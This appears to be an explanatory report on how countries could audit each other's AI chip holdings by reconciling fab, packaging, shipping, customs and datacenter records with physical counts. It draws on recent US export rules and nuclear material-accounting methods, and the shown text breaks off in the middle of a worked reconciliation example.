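# Auditing AI Chip Supply Chains Between Countries: Checking Records of Purchases, Sales, Production and Chips in Transit

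## What would be counted, and why would countries check each other's figures?

An audit of AI chip supply chains is a proposed way for countries to check how many AI chips each of them has. AI chips are the processors that datacenters use to train and run AI models. Each participating country would declare how many of these chips it holds, makes, buys and sells, and where they are. A verifier, meaning another state or an international body, would compare this declaration with the business records of the firms that make, ship, sell and own the chips, and would send inspectors to count the chips. The state being checked is called the inspected state, and under a reciprocal deal each side would be both verifier and inspected state. No rival states have agreed to such an audit. The idea comes from research on how governments could police an agreement to limit or monitor AI development.

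Countries would check each other's figures for much the same reason they do in arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger, so governments may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can see that others do the same. Governments could also be strongly tempted to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. A declaration from such a government would give other countries little assurance unless outsiders could check it.

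Chips are convenient to check because they are physical, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Large AI projects also need computing hardware in bulk, and very few firms can make it, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes in *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board lists the total number of AI chips in use as one thing a verifier could check.

Diplomacy is still far from audits of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected talks about notification, not comprehensive AI governance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, though neither side explained how that would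 work.

### AI chips and the unit for adding them up

Training and running an AI model mostly involves enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done at the same time. AI chips do this far faster than the general-purpose processor in a phone or laptop. Some are graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and other companies have adapted for AI, while others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), were designed for it. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, puts the release price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000 in 2022. It estimates that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

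These figures exclude household electronics. A device that costs less than an H100 almost certainly does not contain one, as the blog Astral Codex Ten notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and hundreds of small chips wired together are a poor substitute because delays between them and a shortage of memory waste much of their nominal power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI progress, sets its threshold using total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The *Compute Forecast* counts chips that score at least 4,000, roughly a quarter of an H100's score, if they also pass a test of performance per unit of chip area. Scher and Thiergart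 adopt the US export criteria instead, but warn that no definition will stay adequate for long. The US government has already had to revise its own, and the threshold would have to change again if someone found a way to pool gaming processors for training. The choice of threshold matters for an audit because no country would declare chips that fall just below it.

AI chips also differ greatly from one another, so that a bare number of chips says little about computing power. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so

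1,000,000 TPUv7 chips × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100-equivalents.

Growth in chip supply can look different depending on whether auditors count chips or computing power. According to estimates on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the chip firm Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer models are more powerful.

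However, peak arithmetic speed is only a rated specification, and memory and the links between chips matter too. Epoch AI's newer index, which accounts for these, shows the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A treaty limit written in H100-equivalents could therefore miss much of what governments care about. It is safer for an audit to record chips by model and number and convert afterwards, so that a dispute about the conversion does not affect the count.

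### From design to datacenter

Many companies handle an AI chip before anyone uses it, and most of them keep accounts. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the policy think tank IAPS, the main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and they take a year or longer to design a new chip. The designer then sends the design files to a fabrication plant, or fab.

The fab builds the circuits layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. For each layer, it lays down material, prints a pattern with ultraviolet light and etches the pattern into the material. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. One company, TSMC, does this for nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Its most advanced printing machines come from a single supplier, ASML in the Netherlands. Huawei's chips are the main exception, because US controls have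 cut the company off from TSMC and it relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. They ship it to TSMC for packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one chip. Before packaging, the wafer is cut into individual dies (the bare processors), which are tested, and the defective ones are discarded. After packaging, the chips go through a second round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

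The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack. Server makers sell to datacenter owners directly or through distributors, so a chip may change hands and cross borders several times. Some chips are hardly sold on the market. Until recently, Google was the only direct customer for its TPUs and put them in its own datacenters. An auditor would find no ordinary sales invoice for these chips, but Google's payments to suppliers such as Broadcom do leave records.

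The figures at each stage also limit what the figures at other stages can be, because each chip model needs a certain amount of wafer area, packaging capacity and memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the organisation tests its sales estimates by comparing the components those chips would need with what the industry could supply. A verifier with access to the real ledgers could make the same comparison with much better data.

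### Agreements that would need a count

The most direct case is a cap on the computing power a country may hold, because compliance cannot be checked without a total to compare with the cap.

A limit on training is less direct. Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain size but still allow people to use existing models. Most AI chips can both train and run models, so the verifier has to know what the chips are doing, which requires knowing where they are. Scher and Thiergart therefore make locating the chips the first step and checking their use the second. If nearly all chips are accounted for and shown to be doing other work, few are left for secret training. But even perfect monitoring of known datacenters would give little assurance if a large stock of chips were somewhere else.

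Registering clusters is less demanding still and involves no ceiling. A state, or the firms in it, would report where large groups of chips are and who runs them, perhaps with notice before a big training run, as in one model that the UN board describes. The register's usefulness depends on how complete it is, and a count of all chips is the obvious way to find out what is missing.

### Why follow chips instead of searching for datacenters

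Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for chips rather than datacenters, even though a datacenter is a large building that cannot move and chips fit in a crate. Their reasons depend on how small a hidden datacenter can be.

A government could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each and link the sites over a network. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a load of that size. A determined government would pay for the split even if it made the run 30% more expensive. This part of Scher and Thiergart's case depends on a forecast that training across scattered sites will get easier. When they wrote, Google had already trained Gemini models across several datacenters, but over its own fast network. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at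 about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. If such training stays that hard, big buildings remain worth looking for, and Scher and Thiergart allow that detection may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter.

Their other two arguments don't depend on a forecast. Most datacenters do ordinary computing, which accounted for over 80% of the industry's power use in 2024, and some run classified government networks. Inspecting them all would be slow and politically difficult, and inspectors would end up looking for AI chips anyway. The chip supply chain is narrow by contrast, with fewer than 20 fabs making the relevant chips.

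More recent public data also suggest that AI chips are easier to trace to their owners than to the buildings that house them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI made these estimates without access to private records. The survey also notes that searching for hidden datacenters becomes intractable as the size threshold falls, because small datacenters look like ordinary buildings and there are far more candidates to check. Scher and Thiergart want to use both methods, but they expect to rely mostly on tracking chips.

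### The stock on the first day, and everything after it

Following chips from the fab works only for chips that have not left it yet. Some 20 million were already out in the world by late 2025, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where the existing ones had gone. So an audit consists of two quite different jobs. One is to establish the stock that exists on the day the agreement starts. The other is to follow every later addition and removal. Together they give the book stock, the number of chips that should exist according to the records:

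book stock = first-day stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped.

The later terms are easier to establish, because the verifier can watch a few fabs and packaging plants from the start. The first term has to be reconstructed from old invoices, owners' reports and inspections, and any error in it carries forward into later totals. For example, a country might have 1.1 million chips on the first day but declare 1 million. If every later entry is correct, the books will balance, but ten years later they will still be short by 100,000 chips, minus any that have broken or worn out.

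From the same fact, *How to Catch a GPU* draws the hopeful conclusion that if no new chip can go missing, the search for hidden capacity has to succeed only once, when a country joins the agreement. The importance of that first search also depends on what the agreement permits afterwards. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that growth continued, the chips added in the first nine months or so would equal the entire initial stock, and an early error would soon become a smaller share of the total, whereas under a freeze its share would not shrink.

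Even if countries report their first-day figures honestly, they need a rule for which chips count as held. Epoch AI estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but had only about 16 million in operation, assuming chips enter use three months after sale. The parties would have to state their stocks as of an agreed cut-off date and include chips in warehouses and on ships.

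### Two ways to cheat

A government that wants chips for secret use can declare chips that are no longer where it says they are, or it can leave chips out of its declaration. Checks that catch one of these methods often miss the other.

The first kind of cheating makes sense when outsiders already know about the chips. If Nvidia's books show a sale of 50,000 chips to a certain company, leaving them out would raise suspicion, so the inspected state declares them at the company's datacenter and then secretly moves them elsewhere. To detect this, inspectors visit, check a random sample of the declared chips, and compare what they find with the stock recorded in the books. The difference, after allowing for chips in transit, is the number of unaccounted-for chips. Cameras and controls at the exits make it harder to remove chips between visits. Chips that report their own location could one day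 replace some of these checks, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a state that has physical access to them.

None of this would find chips that were never declared. An inspector could find every chip in place at a declared site while another 50,000 run in an unlisted building. Technical schemes for monitoring known clusters have the same limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording the data going in and out of a cluster, explicitly excludes undeclared hardware. Baker and colleagues likewise separate accounting for the use of known datacenters from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. To find hidden datacenters, they suggest whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, but they say the effectiveness of all three is unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and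 how loyal they are.

The records audit is the check that can help detect both kinds of cheating: moving declared chips elsewhere and failing to declare chips at all. A resale may show up in the accounts of a buyer or a shipping firm, revealing that a chip has left its declared location. More importantly, a seller's ledger can list chips that no buyer has declared. Smuggling often involves both kinds of cheating, because a chip that goes missing from a declared datacenter in one country turns up as an undeclared chip in another. The verifier therefore needs records from both countries.

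How much the ledgers prove depends on who controls them. When a chip comes from TSMC, with memory from South Korea, and goes to a buyer in a third country, a government that wants to hide it has to falsify or evade records that foreign firms keep. Huawei's chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025. When those chips stay in China, the designer and the buyer both answer to the government whose declaration the verifier is checking, so agreement between their records is weaker evidence.

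## Which records follow an AI chip from factory to datacenter?

Each company that handles an AI chip between the fab and the datacenter keeps its own records, mostly to get paid, trace faults and satisfy customs officers. No single document covers the whole route, and the companies count in different units. A fab counts wafers, a memory maker counts stacks, a packaging plant counts finished chips, and a datacenter owner usually counts servers. The table lists the main records in roughly the order in which companies create them.

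| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Fab | Number of wafers of each design that entered production, with dates | How many working dies came out |
| Yield figures and wafer tests | Fab, chip designer | Number of working dies on each wafer | What happened to the dies afterwards |
| Memory shipments | Memory maker, packaging plant | Number of memory stacks sent to each plant | Which chips the stacks went into |
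| Packaging lots | Packaging plant | Dies and stacks that went in, chips that came out | Who finally bought the chips |
| Final test logs | Testing firm, chip designer | Chips that passed, with their grade | Where the chips went |
| Serial-number lists | Chip designer, board and server makers | Identity of each board and server | Present location |
| Server parts lists | Server maker | Model and number of chips in each server | Later repairs and removals |
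| Invoices and payments | Seller, buyer, banks | Who charged whom, for what and how much | Whether the goods arrived and stayed |
| Customs entries | Trader, customs authority | Declared goods, value, origin and destination | Moves within a country, and often the chip model |
| Bills of lading and air waybills | Carrier, sender, recipient | Route, number of packages, weight | What is actually in the boxes |
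| Datacenter asset registers | Owner or operator | Equipment that the owner lists at each site | Unlisted equipment, and often equipment that belongs to tenants |

### From wafers to tested chips

When a batch of wafers enters production, the fab logs how many there are and which design it will print on them. This sets an upper limit on the number of dies. An H100 die covers 814 square millimetres, and a common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

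dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A),

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 H100 dies, so 1,000 wafers have room for about 63,000.

Some of those dies will not work. If 60% pass their tests, 1,000 wafers give 37,800 good dies, and if 80% pass, they give 50,400. A verifier who saw only the wafer log would not know which figure was closer, so the yield records matter as much as the wafer starts. Understating yield is also an obvious way to hide chips. A fab that understated its yield by five percentage points would have about 3,150 unreported working dies per 1,000 wafers. To rule this out, the verifier would need the original test results for each wafer and evidence of what the fab did with the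 rejects.

Even an honest fab may not know exactly what it is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, explains in its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can forbid the fab to analyse confidential material such as the customer's design file, and that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from that file anyway. The fab can confirm on its own which generation of manufacturing process it used, but it may need information from the packaging company to confirm the number of transistors.

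US regulators had already told fabs to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the US performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a second company to package it into a product that exceeds those limits. The fab's records would then show the correct number of dies, but not that they had become AI chips.

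Memory shipments also limit how many chips can be made, and they come from different companies. Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the usual H100 has five. A delivery of 600,000 stacks is enough for 100,000 H200s or 120,000 H100s. The memory maker knows how many stacks it sent to a packaging plant, but it may not know which product they were for. The plant will also hold some stacks in reserve and ruin others.

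The packaging plant's lot records are the first to count AI chips in the form customers receive. A lot is a batch that goes through the plant together, and its record lists the dies and memory stacks that went in and the packages that came out. The difference between dies and packages matters more for newer chips, because one package may contain several processor dies. Nvidia's B200 contains two, so 100,000 good dies make at most 50,000 B200s. An auditor who counted each die as a chip would get double the right number.

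After packaging, test logs record which chips passed and at what grade. A die with a defect may still be usable, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. The common server version of the H100 has 132 of its 144 processor blocks switched on. Dies that miss the standard for one product may end up in a cheaper one, so the verifier has to track rejects rather than subtract them from the total.

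Most records up to this point give totals for a batch, but serial numbers let an auditor follow individual items. Nvidia's datacenter products have a serial number printed on the circuit board, and the company's management software can read the same number electronically, along with a separate identifier for the processor. If the board maker also records which chip it fitted to which board, and the server maker records which board went into which server, an auditor can trace a server back to a production batch. If either company keeps only totals, the auditor can't trace the server back any further than that company. A serial number also doesn't show where the item is, and someone could copy a label or alter the software that reports the number.

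### From the server maker to the datacenter

Server makers work from parts lists, which an auditor can use to calculate how many chips a given number of servers should contain. Many H100 servers contain eight chips, so 1,000 such servers should contain 8,000. A list for the particular machine that left the factory, with its serial numbers, is more useful than a general list for the product, which shows only what such a machine is supposed to contain. Neither list shows later changes, such as a technician removing two chips for repair.

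An invoice lists the seller, the buyer, the goods and the price. It is good evidence of a sale, particularly with a matching bank payment, but the goods may have gone somewhere else or never left the warehouse. A verifier who adds up invoices can also overcount the supply, because a chip that passes from designer to server maker to distributor to datacenter owner is sold three times and would be counted three times.

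Customs entries cover only goods that cross a border, so a chip that moves within one country usually leaves none. Their categories are also broad. International customs codes group servers with other computers, and bare processors with other integrated circuits. The declared value can help distinguish them, since a server full of AI chips costs far more than an ordinary one.

Carriers issue a bill of lading for sea freight and an air waybill for air freight. These documents show who handed over the goods, who should receive them and what route they took. The description of the contents normally comes from the sender, and the carrier does not open the boxes to check it. The weight is a rough check. An eight-chip Nvidia H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a consignment of 100 should weigh at least 13 tonnes, although boxes of the right weight could still contain something else.

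The last record is the datacenter's asset register. Large owners often keep both a financial register, which accountants use to depreciate equipment, and a technical inventory, which engineers use to maintain it. The financial register may have a single line for a purchase of 500 servers, while the technical inventory may list every board. Neither is independent evidence, because the owner writes both. A company that only rents out the building may know how many racks its tenants have and how much electricity they draw, but not which chips they have installed.

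### What outsiders can see today

Most of these records are private. Outside financial auditors can examine a company's invoices and stock, but they do so to check whether the accounts are materially correct in money terms. They have no reason to find out how many H100s a client owns. The public eventually sees only totals for revenue, investment and inventories.

Estimating the number of chips from such totals requires a price per chip, which varies by buyer. Revenue of $30 million would correspond to 1,200 chips at $25,000 each or about 860 at $35,000. The revenue may also include networking equipment and software. For these reasons, Epoch AI's sales estimates, used in the previous section, combine accounts with other evidence.

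Governments also publish trade statistics, usually as monthly totals by product code and partner country. These can show a sudden rise in server imports, but seldom who bought the servers or which chips were inside. Records of individual shipments are available for some routes. In the United States, for example, trade-data companies sell information from ships' cargo lists, but there is no equivalent public source for aircraft, and expensive servers often travel by air.

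Procurement notices can be more specific. A public body or state-owned company that wants AI servers may publish how many it wants, the performance it requires and, later, the winning bidder. Chinese universities and state-owned telecommunications companies have published such notices. A notice is evidence that the buyer intends to purchase, and the award names a supplier, but the buyer may still cancel the order or change its size. Private companies rarely have to publish their purchases, and armed forces have good reasons to keep theirs secret. The notices are therefore more useful for finding particular buyers than for estimating a national total.

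### Where a chip is sold, delivered and used

Revenue by country is a particularly poor guide to where chips are, because a company may record a sale under the country where it bills the customer. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of its global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are in use there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go directly to their final destinations without entering the country. If both percentages refer to the same sales, an analyst who allocated chips by revenue would overestimate Singapore's share about 22-fold and underestimate the shares of the countries that have the chips.

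A sale billed to one country and delivered to another can be legitimate. An American cloud company might buy 10,000 chips through a purchasing office in Singapore, have a Taiwanese firm build them into servers and install the servers in Malaysia. Nvidia might bill the Singapore office or the Taiwanese firm, depending on which one buys the chips from it. To locate the chips, an auditor needs the delivery address on the shipping documents and confirmation from the site in Malaysia.

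The user may be in yet another country. If the cloud company rents the servers to a Chinese firm, that firm can train a model on chips that never enter China. An agreement that capped the chips located in each country would count these as Malaysian. If it instead capped the computing power available to each country's companies, they would probably count as Chinese, and the verifier would need the cloud company's customer records to identify the user. The parties would have to agree on which way to count before comparing figures, since correct records could otherwise support three different national totals.

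### Huawei and SMIC

For Nvidia chips, outsiders can compare the published accounts of companies in several countries. Nvidia reports its datacenter revenue, TSMC reports revenue by manufacturing process, and the memory makers and large American cloud companies also publish accounts. These figures are too coarse for an audit, but comparing them might reveal a large error in one of them.

Auditors have less to compare for Huawei. It is a private company, and its annual accounts give revenue for broad lines of business but not the number of AI chips it makes. Like Google, it puts some of its chips into its own cloud service, so no outside customer reports buying them.

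SMIC, which makes Huawei's advanced chips in China, is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its quarterly reports include its total wafer shipments and the share of its capacity in use. But SMIC also makes many other products, from phone components to chips that manage power, and the totals do not separate AI chips from the rest. SMIC reports its output in 200-millimetre equivalents, so each 300-millimetre wafer counts as 2.25 wafers. A reader who missed this would overestimate the number of 300-millimetre wafers. To estimate how many AI chips SMIC made, the reader would also need to know how many wafers were for AI chips, how many dies worked and how many dies went into each chip.

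Procurement notices can fill part of this gap when a state-owned buyer names Huawei's products, but they provide little information about sales to private firms or chips that Huawei keeps. Public evidence can therefore support an estimate of Chinese production only with wide error margins. Auditors would have to obtain the wafer, packaging and delivery records held in China.

### What US law already requires companies to record

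US export controls require companies to collect some of the information an audit would need. The controls are meant to stop particular buyers from getting chips, so they focus on risky sales and do not produce a register of the chips everyone holds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's foundry rule of January 2025 applies at the start of the supply chain. It presumes that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show that an exception applies. Fabs and packaging companies could rely on a government list of approved designers, a list of approved packaging companies, or criteria for "authorized" designers. The rule also improved reporting on newer customers, whom the agency considered more likely to divert chips. These reports can reveal who is behind an unfamiliar order, but the rule was not meant to count the output of large, established designers.

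In November 2026 the government removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in China and a number of other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), statements by fabs and packaging companies about the finished chip will no longer be enough in many of these cases, and the designer generally has to be approved or authorized. Foundries now have to check the designer's location and its ultimate parent. This information would help an auditor find out who is behind a shell company, provided the foundry identified the real parent.

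A second rule covers licensed sales to China. Since 15 January 2026, the US government has reviewed applications to sell the H200 and comparable or weaker chips there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to state how many units of the model have gone to commercial customers in the United States for domestic use, and to show that exports of the model to China and Macau stay within 50% of the total shipped to US customers for domestic use since the model's launch.

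The limit is written in total processing performance, but units of the same model have the same score, so for a single model it can be counted in chips. If American customers had received 800,000 H200s, up to 400,000 could go to China.

This gives the US government something close to a running national total of shipments for one chip model. The total does not show how many of the chips are still in use, and it leaves out those that American companies installed abroad. It exists only for models that someone applies to sell to China.

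An independent American laboratory must test every shipment under this policy before export. It may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, and it must confirm the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds. The tests must take place in the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country before going to China this way, which adds two customs entries to its history. The tests guard against exporting a more powerful chip under the wrong name. They do little to confirm the quantity, because all 50 chips in a sample could pass whether the shipment held 1,000 chips or 1,100.

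The applicant must also describe the buyer's security and customer checks and list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of these certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not guarantee that an inspector will visit the Chinese site and count the chips after delivery.

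### The November 2026 rule on overseas datacenters

The newest US rule deals with chips that stay outside China but serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. The government may still revise it.

Companies now need a licence to supply AI chips that they know will go to a datacenter providing a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Datacenters count together only if they pool their resources over a network, so a Chinese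 company could spread its computing power over several smaller, separately operated sites without any of them reaching the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and datacenters to examine who owns or controls their customers, but it does not require every overseas datacenter to publish its customers' names. An exporter must also obtain information about the datacenter's own checks and keep it on record. Two law firms' accounts differ slightly on what happens if the datacenter refuses to provide this information. National Law Review describes a refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead, whereas Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the exporter will be presumed to know of a forbidden use. Either way, a datacenter that wants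 more chips has a strong reason to cooperate.

If a datacenter begins to provide more than the threshold to the restricted companies after the chips are delivered, it needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Sites that already did so before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. The licence records could help a verifier connect chips in one country with users in another. They would not show the total number of chips abroad, because a datacenter with no restricted customers could have 50,000 chips without needing such a licence.

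The same rule introduced a report that is closer to an auditor's needs. Exporters now need licences to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where the US government sees a heightened risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents can receive chips there without a licence, provided that the supplier files a monthly report. As National Law Review sets out, the supplier must give:

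- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the export-control category, product name and model code;
- the processing performance, quantity and date.

Suppose a supplier sends 2,000 H200s to an American company's datacenter in Malaysia in January 2027. The report is due on 1 February, the first business day of the next month, and a verifier with access to it could compare the quantity and destination with the datacenter's asset register. The required fields do not include serial numbers. If the site already had another 2,000 H200s, the report alone could not show which ones were new, or whether the chips an inspector later saw were the ones reported.

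The reporting rule also covers only some sales. Chips for other companies in the five countries need a licence, so the government gets information about them through the licensing process. The rule excludes American companies' domestic purchases and chips installed before it began. The reports could help an auditor update a count of the chips in Malaysia or Brazil, but the auditor would still need another source for the starting figure.

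It is uncertain how long the rule will last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had advised that providing computing power was a service and so not subject to export controls. The agency had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed to change, and a court might agree. The rule's predecessor, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025, was never enforced, and the November rule formally abolished it. Countries that base an audit on one government's regulations could lose the records if that government changes its policy.

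The January 2026 rule refers to a five-year retention period for export records, and the H100 came out in 2022. Exporters could therefore start discarding paperwork for the earliest H100 sales in 2027, unless another law or a business need made them keep it. A verifier would need these records, among others, to reconstruct the stock of chips on the first day of an agreement. Governments could ask companies to keep the records well before agreeing on who may inspect them.

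### Who may see the records

Records that companies report to one government are not automatically available to others. Licence applications and monthly reports go to US authorities, and US export law generally protects companies' licensing information from public disclosure. A fab's customer records may also be confidential under its contracts. Another government would need the company's consent, an order under its own law or an agreement with the US government to see these records.

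In July 2025, Malaysia introduced permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips. These permits can help the authorities track chips that leave or pass through the country, but they don't show how many have arrived and stayed. On 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records on chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies that import the chips so that it could stop unauthorized re-exports.

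Malaysia's own government therefore lacked a list that an auditor would need to begin work there. In November, the minister said that datacenters would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The import figures would supply the missing records of chips entering the country. Power use could help officials notice a site that runs many more chips than it reports.

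Singapore claims to be in a stronger position. Prime Minister Wong said that the government tracks the chips in the country and knows exactly how datacenters there deploy them, HeadTopics reports. He also offered to help the US check them, and US officials had already visited a Singaporean datacenter company in June 2025 to verify a shipment. That cooperation covers chips in Singapore, but many more are billed there and delivered elsewhere. To check those, an auditor would have to obtain the delivery records and then seek access in the countries that received the chips.

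## How would auditors match purchases, sales and stocks?

With the records in hand, auditors would calculate how many AI chips the inspected state should have and compare that number with how many inspectors find there. The method comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks by which international inspectors make sure that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry that draws on definitions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the equation as

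MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the physical stock at the start of a period, X is everything added to it, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The result, MUF, is the material unaccounted for.

For AI chips, the part in brackets is the book stock: the opening stock plus production and purchases from abroad, minus sales abroad and retirements (chips that have broken down or that their owners have scrapped). Auditors would then calculate

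unaccounted-for chips = book stock − chips in transit − physical count.

They would subtract chips in transit because a buyer's books may already include them although inspectors cannot yet find them at any site.

The difference auditors should tolerate depends on what they are counting. The Department of Energy's entry distinguishes places that hold separate items from places that handle material in bulk, such as powders or liquids. For items, the difference should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem, though it may only be an accounting mistake. For bulk material, some difference is normal because measurements are uncertain and processing is messy. Finished AI chips are items, so every missing chip needs an explanation. A fab is more like a bulk plant, because an uncertain share of the dies on each wafer fails.

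Auditors would therefore do better to keep separate balances for factories and datacenters, and to allow a margin of error only for the factories. Suppose a packaging plant's figures for dies received and dies scrapped have independent standard errors of 300 and 400, and its other figures are exact. The standard error of the balance is then √(300² + 400²) = 500 dies. A difference of 400 dies could easily be measurement error, but 2,000 dies is four standard errors and would need explaining.

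### A worked example

The figures below are invented. The last column shows which kind of false entry would help the inspected state hide chips.

| Line | Chips | False entry that would hide chips |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | Too low |
| Production | + 200,000 | Too low |
| Purchases from abroad | + 300,000 | Too low |
| Sales abroad | − 50,000 | Too high |
| Retirements | − 30,000 | Too high |
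| Book stock | 1,420,000 | |
| Chips in transit | − 20,000 | Too high |
| Physical count | − 1,385,000 | Too high |
| Unaccounted for | 15,000 | |

The 15,000 unaccounted-for chips are about 1% of the book stock. Someone may have moved them to a secret site, but a late delivery or an unrecorded batch of scrapped chips would produce the same discrepancy.

The balance also depends on accurate entries. If the state claims to have destroyed 30,000 chips but destroyed only 20,000 and kept the other 10,000 somewhere else, the result would still be 15,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes ways to guard against such false claims. Inspectors could watch the destruction in person, with cameras running when they are away, or the agreement could require owners to store old chips until they are useless. Baker offers these as examples of how inspectors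 could use methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons, and does not recommend any particular scheme.

Auditors would also need to keep a running list of unresolved differences, because missing chips drop out of the books when a new period begins. The nuclear equation starts each period with the physical stock, which here is the 1,385,000 chips counted plus the 20,000 in transit, or 1,405,000. That total excludes the 15,000 missing chips, so next year's balance could be exactly zero without anyone having found them. The list would also help auditors tell a delay from a diversion, since only late chips turn up in the next count, and it would expose a state that removed 5,000 chips every quarter in the hope that each loss would look like a clerical error.

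### Comparing the seller's figure with the buyer's

Now suppose that the foreign sellers' records show 312,000 chips sold to the inspected state, which has declared 300,000. If the other 12,000 went straight to a secret site, they are missing from both the state's book stock and the physical count, so its own balance does not change:

with the buyer's figure: 1,420,000 − 20,000 − 1,385,000 = 15,000

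with the seller's figure: 1,432,000 − 20,000 − 1,385,000 = 27,000

Even a balance of zero would not rule out these 12,000 chips, which only the seller's records reveal.

Nuclear accountants track this kind of mismatch too, and call it the shipper/receiver difference. The European Nuclear Society defines it as the difference between the sender's figure for a batch of material and the receiver's measurement of it. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* lists it separately from material unaccounted for.

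Comparing batches is more useful than comparing national totals. If the chips in the example came in servers of eight, the sellers shipped 39,000 servers and the buyers recorded 37,500, so the auditors are looking for 1,500 servers. Going through the shipments one by one, they might find all 1,500 on a ship that sailed just before the cut-off date. The sellers had booked the sale and the buyers had not. Adding the 12,000 chips to both the book stock and the chips in transit brings the result back to where it was:

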